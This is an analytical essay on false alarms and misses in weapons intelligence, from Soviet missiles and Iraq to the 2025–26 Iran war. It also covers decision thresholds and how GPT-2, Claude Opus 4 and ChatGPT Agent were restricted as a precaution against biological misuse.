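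The agency is also worried about another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let inspectors see. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA said in November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned". The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Supporters of the war can point to the plant as the kind of hidden danger they feared, while critics can reply that the attacks gave Iran its excuse for keeping inspectors out. Both are right, so a first strike makes waiting riskier the next time and a second strike easier to justify.

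### How much time the attacks gained

In a leaked report, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged with low confidence that the June 2025 strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, and the Pentagon later claimed they had set it back by up to two years.

The most detailed published figures are those that anonymous sources gave Reuters in May 2026, in the report that the Miami Herald carried:

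| | Time Iran would need to build a bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the strikes of June 2025 | About three to six months |
| After those strikes | About nine months to a year |
| May 2026, after two months of war | Unchanged |

The published figures conflict. A short summary of the Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) gives nine months as the estimate before June 2025, but the full text gives nine months only as the lower figure afterwards. The Pentagon's figure of two years may also measure the time Iran needs to repair its plants, rather than the time it needs to make one bomb from uranium it already has.

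On these figures, the 2025 strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back about half a year, and by May the 2026 war had set it back no further. American attacks in 2026 focused on conventional forces, leaders and arms factories, though Israel hit several nuclear sites. The uranium also survived. The IAEA cannot account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. It believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of the programme, said this material was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium.

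If the war did not delay a bomb, *M* was close to zero, and no probability of a weapons programme could have justified the war on nuclear grounds. But the estimate may leave out some of the benefit. Rubio and other officials argued that Iran could no longer defend its nuclear sites, which would make it easier to stop a later attempt. David Albright, a former inspector, thought Israel's killing of leading scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. In any case, the decision should be judged by what its makers could reasonably have expected in February, and they may have expected Iran to give up its uranium in a deal.

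### What the war has cost

The Business Times' *US, Iran envoys head for talks, Israeli strikes continue after ceasefire* (2026) reported that at least 7,000 people had died by mid-June, mostly in Iran and Lebanon. The deadliest attack on American soldiers, a drone strike in Kuwait, killed six. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, causing a global energy crisis.

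The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April and an interim deal in June, but neither lasted. On 10 July Trump said that talks would continue but the ceasefire was over, according to CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that US intelligence analysts judged in July that American strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, and described the two countries as stuck between peace and war. American forces struck Iran again around the start of September, after attacks on tankers.

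By 13 November the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion. Israel National News' *Iran war costs US $48.3 billion* (2026) explains that the figure covers operations and replacing equipment and ammunition, but not the billions of dollars in damage to American bases. The naval blockade of Iran costs about $32.5 million a day. Crawford's total for the wars in Iraq and Syria is 37 times the $48.3 billion, but it covers two decades and includes many costs that the Pentagon's figure leaves out.

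In early December the blockade was still in place and ships in the strait were still coming under attack. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and that Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once a new Israeli government took office.

### Whether the war gave Iran a reason to build

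An Israeli attack, aided by US intelligence, killed Ali Khamenei at the start of the war, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. In July 2026 the New York Times reported that US agencies thought Mojtaba was "far more interested" in a nuclear weapon than his father had been. According to the Times, the elder Khamenei had sworn off building a bomb, and many American officials believed he meant it. The Right Scoop's *US intel believes Iran's new supreme leader wants nukes* (2026), a post on a pro-Trump blog, quotes the article at length. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) describes a more specific assessment, that Mojtaba wants a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Iran had also moved troops to protect a fortified nuclear site from a possible commando raid.

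These are the latest published assessments of Iran's intentions. They come from anonymous officials, and Iran's leaders could want a bomb without having ordered one built. Still, the assessments describe a greater danger than the agencies saw in March 2025.

Critics consider this the war's worst result. The United States acted on a threat that its agencies had not found, removed the man who had held the programme back, and showed his successor that a country with enriched uranium but no bomb can be attacked twice in nine months. The blog's author dismisses this criticism as an attempt to blame Trump for revealing how extreme the regime already was. That objection has some merit, because Mojtaba Khamenei may have wanted a bomb long before the war, and his father was old and would have needed a successor soon anyway.

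But the supporters' case makes the critics' claim more plausible. Israel argued in 2025 that Iran was hurrying towards a bomb because it had lost Hezbollah's protection. If weakness pushes Iran's leaders towards nuclear weapons, destroying their air defences, factories and conventional forces should push them harder.

The war also made a bomb harder to build, so a stronger motive does not necessarily mean a greater danger. Suppose that without the attacks there was a 20% chance of Iran trying to build a bomb within five years, and that an attempt had an 80% chance of success. The chance of an Iranian bomb would have been 16%. Now suppose the attacks cut the chance of success to 40%. The overall chance would fall to 12% if they also raised the chance of an attempt to 30%, but rise to 20% if they raised it to 50%. It would stay the same if the chance of an attempt doubled to 40%. Nobody knows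 the real numbers well enough to say whether the attacks raised or lowered the danger.

The threshold formula can include this effect, but people usually count only deaths and money in *F*. When the target can respond by building the weapon, *F* should also include the added chance that it will. Garthoff made the same objection to overestimating Soviet missiles, but in that case the United States was only buying weapons. A state that has been bombed has a much more direct reason to want a deterrent.

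If Iran builds a bomb in the next few years, supporters of the war will say that Iran had wanted one all along, and critics will say that the war persuaded it to build one. The bomb would be equally good evidence for both claims. To decide between them, investigators would need to know what Ali Khamenei intended before June 2025, and the attacks have made that harder to find out.

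## How often each error occurred and how institutions weighted them

Famous cases such as Iraq and Iran are a poor guide to how often intelligence agencies make each error, because inquiries and journalists look for failures and seldom write about estimates that were right. Several researchers have instead counted the mistakes in large sets of judgments. Their findings differ on whether agencies mostly underestimate or overestimate nuclear programmes.

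### Counting the errors

Alexander Bollfrass makes the strongest claim that underestimates are the more common error. He spent several years in government archives comparing how well US, British, and West and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority, a political science site, that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, and that the overestimate of Iraq was a rare exception. He also calculated that US and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. His article doesn't give the number of estimates or explain how he scored partly correct ones, so the ten-to-one ratio is hard to check.

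Montgomery and Mount (2006) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Misunderestimation*. They examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found far more overestimates than underestimates or correct estimates. *Weapons grade*, Koch's magazine profile of Montgomery, reports that the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Some of those findings of overestimation may turn out to be wrong. In 2010 Montgomery doubted American warnings about a North Korean programme to enrich uranium, but that November North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant.

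Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, tested whether US agencies could tell which countries wanted nuclear weapons or would later seek them. He found 199 testable judgments in estimates from 1957 to 1966. He counted a judgment as correct if the agencies gave something a better than even chance and it happened, usually within ten years, or gave it a worse than even chance and it didn't. They were right 78% of the time. Percentages in the study's online appendix make it possible to work out both kinds of error:

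| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 43 | 156 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |
| Hit rate | 78% | 77% |
| False alarm rate | 72% | 8% |

In the 1950s the agencies could hardly tell countries with nuclear ambitions from those without. They expected such ambitions in 78% of the cases where they existed and in 72% of those where they didn't, which gives a *d′* of only about 0.2. In the 1960s they caught the same share of real cases with far fewer false alarms, and *d′* rose to about 2.1. If they had only become more reluctant to raise an alarm, the hit rate would have fallen too.

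Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. In the 1950s they wrongly expected, at least twice for each country, that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany would seek nuclear weapons. In the 1960s they judged the same countries much more accurately. New spy satellites do not explain the change, because they mostly photographed other countries' nuclear sites. But the 199 judgments are not independent. Japan and West Germany account for 40 of them, so a change of mind about a few countries could have produced much of the improvement.

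Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) has the largest count, though it is not specifically about weapons. It uses 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time.

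These officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should have added up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% in 244.

Friedman calls this a bias towards false positives and suggests that it contributes to exaggerated threats. It can do so only when officials are asked whether a threat exists. They will tend to put the chance too high when asked whether Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme, but also when asked whether Iraq has abandoned it. Governments usually ask the first kind of question, so the bias probably does favour false alarms. Friedman recommends having analysts divide the probability among several explanations,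 which for Iraq's aluminium tubes would have been centrifuges, rockets and anything else. His results come from quick survey answers, though, and analysts argue over a formal estimate for weeks, which might reduce the bias or make it worse.

### Why the counts disagree

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies asked different questions. Bollfrass mainly measured whether agencies knew how far a nuclear programme had progressed. A government that is building a bomb hides the work, so analysts who report only what they can confirm will usually underestimate its progress. Forecasts of which countries will seek nuclear weapons tend to overestimate the number. Many countries have been able to build a bomb but few have chosen to, so analysts who rely on technical ability will predict too many nuclear states. US agencies did this in the 1950s, and Bollfrass (2021) notes in *Separating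 Isotope Facts from Fallacies* that earlier studies of US forecasts had found a general tendency to overestimate.

Montgomery and Mount also asked about progress, so their disagreement with Bollfrass is harder to explain. They gave each country one verdict, whereas he scored individual estimates. If an agency is right about a country nine times and badly wrong once, his method records nine successes and one failure, while theirs may record only a failure. Their cases also go back to Germany in the 1940s, while his ratio starts in the 1960s. These differences could account for much of the gap, but the researchers probably also judged some of the same estimates differently.

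US and British assessments of India overestimated some nuclear risks and missed others, depending on the question. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, US agencies thought India would probably decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years and could have about a dozen by 1970. Bollfrass finds that no such arsenal appeared for another two decades. British assessors also overestimated how quickly India could build a weapon. Both governments failed to warn of India's nuclear test in May 1974, although US agencies had put the chance of one at roughly even in 1972. British assessors had promised six months' warning of most kinds of test, but they assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India did use it, and said the explosion was peaceful. Afterwards the agencies overestimated how eager India was to turn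 its device into a weapon.

Bollfrass found that clear overestimates were a minority of the judgments about India and Argentina. US, British and West German analysts usually described a country's present capabilities accurately but had much more trouble judging its intentions, and more raw intelligence did not reliably help them do so. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) points out a similar split in the 2007 estimate on Iran, in which the agencies greatly changed their view of Iran's intent but not of its capability.

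A minister who wants to correct for past errors should therefore use the record that matches the question. If analysts say that a known bomb programme is five years from success, Bollfrass's ratio suggests that it may be closer. If they say that a country with a large nuclear industry will decide to build a bomb, the record of 1950s forecasts gives some reason to doubt them. Both corrections rest on Cold War nuclear records, and nobody has published a comparable count for chemical or biological weapons.

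### The weapons cases side by side

A count of errors gives a slightly wrong date the same weight as the invasion of Iraq. Individual cases are more useful for comparing how much harm the errors did and who suffered it.

| Case | Error feared | Error made | Main cost | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers and missiles | A miss | False alarms in the 1950s, misses in the 1960s, false alarms again from the late 1970s | Surplus weapons and perhaps a faster arms race | US taxpayers, and everyone at risk from a nuclear war |
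| Soviet biological weapons | Neither, since the subject had low priority | A miss | Up to 14 years of lost preparation, especially against smallpox | People in the West without immunity, though no attack came |
| Yellow rain | A miss | Probably a false alarm | Lost credibility | The US government |
| Iraq, 2002 | A miss | A false alarm | At least 300,000 violent deaths and most of $1.79 trillion, though not all of it because of the estimate | Mostly Iraqis, then foreign troops and US taxpayers |
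| Syria's reactor | A false alarm in Washington, a miss in Israel | Both missed the reactor for years but identified it correctly in 2007 | Little, because Israel found it before it started | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Iran, 2025–26 | A miss, among Israeli and American leaders | No known error in the US agencies' judgment that Iran was not building a bomb, but officials claimed in 2026 without public evidence that it was rebuilding | At least 7,000 deaths by mid-June 2026, and $48.3 billion | Mostly people in Iran and Lebanon, then US taxpayers |

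The six cases cannot show how common each error is, because they are all well known and most are failures. They do show that the people who set the threshold for war seldom bear most of the cost of a false alarm. Officials in Washington feared an attack on Americans, but most of those who died in Iraq were Iraqis. Leaders who consider only their own citizens will set *F* too low. Suppose a mistaken war would do nine times as much harm as mistakenly holding back, which gives a threshold of 90%. If foreigners would suffer eight ninths of the war's harm and the leaders ignore that share, the two errors look equally bad and the threshold drops to 50%.

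With the Soviet missile estimates, by contrast, American taxpayers paid for the extra weapons. But this cost was also easy to ignore, because millions of people shared it over many years and nobody could tell which missiles were unnecessary.

### The last publicised error

No intelligence agency has published a cost ratio, so researchers have to infer one from how agencies behave. McClelland suggests that the ratio seems to change because a well-publicised error leads an agency to guard against repeating it and so to commit the opposite error. His main example is the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, followed by the false alarm over Iraq.

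McClelland gives a second example from the Persian Gulf. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at an American frigate, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but had not judged it hostile. On 3 July 1988 another American warship, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He thinks the Stark attack probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. He presents the reversal in intelligence agencies only as reasonable speculation.

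In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call the same cycle "accountability ping-pong". Different critics attack an agency for each error in turn, and the agency keeps moving its threshold without getting better at telling real threats from harmless cases.

The theory can be checked against other episodes in which an error came to light:

| Error | What the agencies did next | Does it fit? |
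|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap (false alarm) | Kept forecasting far too many Soviet missiles until 1961 | No |
| Missile gap (false alarm) | Forecast too few missiles in the 1960s | Yes |
| Missile forecasts of the 1960s (miss) | Forecast too many warheads from 1978 | Yes |
| Israel's nuclear programme (miss, reviewed in 1961) | Raised few false alarms about other countries up to 1966 | No |
| India's nuclear test of 1974 (miss) | Overestimated India's weapons plans | Yes |
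| Iraq's nuclear programme in 1990 (miss) | Stayed cautious for ten years, then overestimated it in 2002 | Partly |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 (miss) | Declined to endorse the claim that Iraq was working with al-Qaida | No |
| Iraq's weapons in 2002 (false alarm) | Warned with high confidence in 2005 that Iran was determined to build a bomb | No |

Three of the eight episodes fit the theory, one fits partly and four do not. This is a problem for the theory, because a coin toss would predict at least as well which of two directions an agency will lean. Eight episodes are too few to settle the matter, and there are reasons some of them might not fit. For example, the 1961 review of the Israeli failure was kept secret from the public. But vivid pairs such as the Stark and the Vincennes are weak evidence for the theory, because many of an agency's errors would follow one of the opposite kind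 even if they came in random order.

A better test compares two agencies assessing the same target after different failures, as Cullen Nutt does in a study that Bakich (2019) reviews in *Article Review 119*. Israeli intelligence had completely missed Libya's nuclear programme and then urgently pursued signs of a Syrian one. US intelligence had helped uncover the Libyan programme but had been wrong about Iraq, and it was much slower to draw conclusions about Syria. Nutt argues that the two had very similar information until the spring of 2007, so their past failures explain the difference. Dick Cheney's persistent questions did not sway the American analysts, which counts against political pressure as the cause.

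Iraq cannot explain all of the American caution, however, because the CIA had already concluded in the late 1990s that Syria was not seeking nuclear weapons. Bakich adds that Nutt considers only nuclear programmes. The attacks of 2001 were a failure of counterterrorism, so if the theory were right, analysts should have seen links between Iraq and al-Qaida, and mostly they did not. McClelland partly answers this by arguing that different parts of an agency learn from different failures. US terrorism analysts were indeed more inclined to see those links than regional experts were.

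A recent failure probably affects agencies that agree it was serious, but the effect is too irregular to predict their next error. Miller's figures also show that an agency can become more accurate after a failure without making the opposite error more often.

### Blame

Analysts may also set their threshold by what would happen to them personally. A former US assistant secretary of state made this argument in the Financial Times' *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004). He wrote that governments held large inquiries after Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 2001 but had rarely examined exaggerated warnings. He thought the false alarm over Iraq might be the first to receive the scrutiny normally given to a missed disaster. If a miss ends careers and a false alarm passes unnoticed, an analyst has far more to lose from a miss than from a false alarm, regardless of how much each error would harm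 the country.

He also explains why this caution does not always lead to alarming policies. Political leaders usually want to hear that their plans will work, so they push back against pessimistic analysts. Over Iraq, the leaders were even more pessimistic than the analysts, and nobody pushed back against the pessimism.

Overestimates do not dominate the record, as they would if blame worked only in this way. US agencies forecast too few Soviet missiles for most of the 1960s, and Miller's data contain more misses than false alarms from 1960 to 1966. Blame may instead make analysts vague. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency facing unpredictable criticism will hedge its statements until nobody can prove them wrong. Miller found 253 judgments about nuclear intentions but had to exclude 54 of them (21%) because they used words such as "could" or "might". A vague estimate protects its author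 from blame for both false alarms and misses, but it lets ministers interpret it according to their own fears.

### Mission

An institution's job can bias its estimates for decades, regardless of its last mistake. The clearest example is US Air Force intelligence, whose high forecasts of Soviet missiles helped justify its own service's bombers and missiles. The CIA, the Army and the Navy had experienced the same intelligence failures but forecast fewer Soviet missiles, so the last publicised error cannot explain the disagreement.

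Montgomery thinks a government's existing policy often distorts its nuclear estimates. He points out that US warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations worsened. The timing gives his view some support, but North Korea's actions could also have worsened relations.

West Germany is a counterexample. It was selling nuclear technology to Argentina and had a commercial reason to play down the danger. But in 1974 its foreign intelligence service reported that Argentina, Israel and South Africa could produce nuclear weapons in a relatively short time. Bollfrass thinks Argentina hardly belonged in that group, so the error ran against West Germany's commercial interest.

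An agency's mission explains lasting differences from other agencies better than the other two theories, but it cannot explain why the agency's estimates rise and fall while its mission stays the same. In the Soviet case, these causes probably acted together. The Air Force had a constant reason to forecast high, and embarrassment over the missile gap may have made rival agencies more willing to forecast low.

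### Counting the cost of a miss twice

If any of these influences leads an analyst to inflate a probability, the fear of a miss counts twice, because the minister's threshold for acting already allows for it. Suppose the true probability of a weapons programme is 20% and the minister will act above 30%. The minister should not act, but will do so if an analyst who fears a miss reports 40%.

Odds show how far the analyst has in effect moved the minister's threshold. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so the analyst has multiplied the odds by about 2.7. If an analyst multiplies the odds by *k* in every report, the minister will act whenever

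$$k \times \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{M}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{kM}$$

This has the same effect as multiplying the cost ratio by *k*. If *k* is 2.7, the minister who chose a threshold of 30% will unknowingly act whenever the true probability is above about 14%.

The effect grows as a report passes through more hands. If an analyst, an editor and an agency head each double the odds, a true probability of 20% reaches the minister as 67%. Garthoff described a real case in which both analysts and policymakers hedged over Soviet forces.

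A minister who knows about the hedging can correct for it only if the analysts always hedge by the same amount, and they have no reason to. If the minister cuts a reported 40% to 20% in a case where the analysts did not hedge, the government will not act on a threat that was above its threshold.

Analysts sometimes have good reason to worry that a minister will ignore a 20% chance of something terrible. They can still report 20% and describe separately what would happen if the threat were real.

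### Should assessors weigh the costs at all?

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison requires much better evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

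Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, and should instead report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit all of them. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the claim that the probability is 70%, and must have judged the evidence for that claim good enough. Jeffrey answered that a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a hypothesis, and that holding such a belief is different from accepting a second hypothesis about it.

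Jeffrey's position suits an intelligence estimate because generals, diplomats and legislators all read the same document but face different decisions. Tetlock and Mellers propose much the same division of labour for intelligence agencies. Analysts would give numerical probabilities, and the agencies would score them by a rule that penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. An analyst who regularly exaggerated threats to get a minister's attention would score poorly. Elected leaders would decide how to weigh the two errors. If they thought even a 1% chance of missing a threat was intolerable, they could defend that view in public, but they could not press analysts to raise their estimates.

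Tetlock and Mellers understand why politicians might not want to say publicly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one radioactive bomb in an American city. If they said no miss was acceptable, the agencies would have to raise an alarm about almost everything. Politicians may therefore prefer to let analysts make the trade-off quietly and then blame them for any errors.

The proposal also assumes that the probabilities are accurate enough to be useful. The officials in Friedman's study had an average error score of 0.280, where zero is perfect and answering 50% to every question gets 0.250. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, which is still worse than answering 50% every time. However, many of these officials were not intelligence analysts, and Miller's results suggest that a formal estimate can be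 much more accurate than a quick personal guess.

Rudner's argument is strongest for the decisions an agency makes before it settles on a final probability, such as which countries to watch, when to stop checking a source and whether a faint sign deserves a warning. The agency cannot do everything, so it has to consider which mistakes would be worst. The CIA made such a decision in 2002 when it refused to get the specifications of the Italian rocket. One more document could have changed its analysts' minds, and a mistake could help to start a war.

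The best rule for an intelligence agency therefore draws on each philosopher. The consequences of error should influence where analysts look and how hard they check, but not the probability they report. This also removes most of the double counting, since searching harder for a dangerous weapon doesn't make it more likely to exist.

The rule works only when one person assesses the threat and another decides how to respond. The captains of the Stark and the Vincennes had to do both within minutes, so they could not avoid weighing the costs. Their superiors could have calmly weighed the deaths from both kinds of mistake beforehand and told the captains how sure they had to be before firing.

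## AI developers that restricted models before the danger was proven

Like the captains of the Stark and the Vincennes, a company that develops an AI model both judges the danger and decides how to respond, though it has far more time. American leaders suffered little from the false alarm over Iraq. An AI company, however, loses customers if it restricts a harmless model, while strangers would suffer most of the harm if it released a dangerous one. It therefore has a reason to prefer a missed threat to a false alarm. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have several times restricted a model without proof that it was dangerous.

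### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It could write several paragraphs that mostly made sense. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and released a version that, according to MIT Technology Review, was 8% of the size.

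OpenAI's evidence that GPT-2 could be dangerous was the quality of the model's writing. On familiar topics, GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI presented no test of whether the model would help propagandists more than the methods they already had. It also had no written rule about how much evidence it needed. In its charter, it had predicted only that safety concerns would one day reduce what it published. OpenAI called its decision to restrict the model an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

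OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, in a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their cause. But when OpenAI released the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

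Sceptics of later warnings about AI have often cited GPT-2 as a false alarm. They are right that the harm did not appear in those nine months, but GPT-2 could write text that many readers believed. Its developers overestimated how useful that ability would be to people who wanted to deceive.

The restriction itself is unlikely to have prevented the harm. From August anyone could download a version half the size of the full model, and readers found its text almost as credible, scoring it 6.72 out of 10 compared with 6.91 for the full model. Propagandists who lacked only convincing text could therefore already generate it. However, OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and a careful propagandist would have tried to avoid notice.

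Withholding the full model had little benefit because other people could build their own. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling also reproduced it that month. The restriction could therefore delay misuse by months at most, so *M* was small.

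The false alarm also did little harm. Many researchers resented OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-2 because they could not check the company's results without the code and training details, but no business depended on the model yet. Some other developers copied the practice of releasing a model in stages. Any lasting harm was probably to OpenAI's credibility, and nobody has measured it.

### Biology in 2025

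By 2025 both companies had written rules for deciding when a model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. One threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using such a weapon.

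Anthropic says its policy also requires the stronger safeguards both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to release the model with weaker safeguards. US analysts put a similar burden on Iraq in 2002, but they then reported that the weapons existed, whereas Anthropic said openly that it did not know whether its model had reached the threshold.

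Anthropic first used the stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stood in for steps towards a weapon. Some of the outside experts whom Anthropic asked to probe it for dangerous behaviour said that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. None of this showed that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

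The rule did not trigger safeguards for every new model. Using the same tests, Anthropic had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, and it found that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation as Opus 4, did not approach it either. Anthropic also acted early because it expected later models to need the safeguards and wanted to find faults in the safeguards before then.

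In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a model that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but as a precaution it treated the model's capability as High. It used almost the same words when it gave GPT-5 a High rating soon afterwards. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without comprehensive safeguards.

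ChatGPT Agent may have been no more dangerous than models OpenAI had already released. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the company's tests, found that the model performed about as well as earlier ones such as o3. If so, the change in July came more from a lower threshold than from new evidence of ability. But the tests may have missed a real difference, because the new model could also use a command line and reach a wider range of users.

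### What the biology safeguards cost

Neither company withdrew its model from sale. Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read questions and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. The company also paid people to find ways around the classifiers, and adopted more than 100 security measures to prevent theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which would slow a thief trying to copy the model's enormous file.

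Classifiers also make both kinds of error. They sometimes block legitimate questions, which Anthropic called inevitable, and testers found a small number of ways to get past them. Anthropic expected the wrongly blocked questions to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and arranged exemptions for organisations it had vetted. It said the classifiers needed only "moderate" extra computing power. Its report gave no figures for the wrongly blocked questions or the computing power, so nobody outside the company can calculate *F*. *F* was clearly much smaller than it would have been if Anthropic had kept the model off the market. Anthropic could also reverse the decision, and said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

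### Novices in the laboratory

Both companies worried that a model might let a beginner do what only a trained biologist could do before. Computer-based tests gave them reason to. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 beat 94% of expert virologists early in 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But answering questions about an experiment is very different from doing one.

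Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the physical work directly. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

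The trial is unusually good evidence about the 2025 decisions because of the models and participants it included. The models were the Claude Opus 4 series, o3, and later GPT-5, among others, all without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Most participants were science undergraduates, who are similar to the people described in Anthropic's definition.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
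|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core tasks: researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The models made no significant difference to the main result, but they may have helped a little with parts of the work. Participants with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

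So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Suppose that before the trial someone thought the models were equally likely to double the odds or do nothing, and that the trial had a 5% chance of a false positive if they did nothing. A finding of no significant difference should lower that person's probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the alternative to no effect were instead a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability should fall from 50% to 22%.

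Results from computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 10 novices with no scientific background answered written questions and 47 others who could program did longer tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models were apparently much better at helping people find an answer than at helping them put it into practice.

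Hong and colleagues thought that beginners might not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. A later study of the participants' conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), points to a simpler cause. It found that the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, while the 2026 models it tested were more accurate. Better models can remove bad advice, but they would have changed little if poor manual skill had been the only obstacle.

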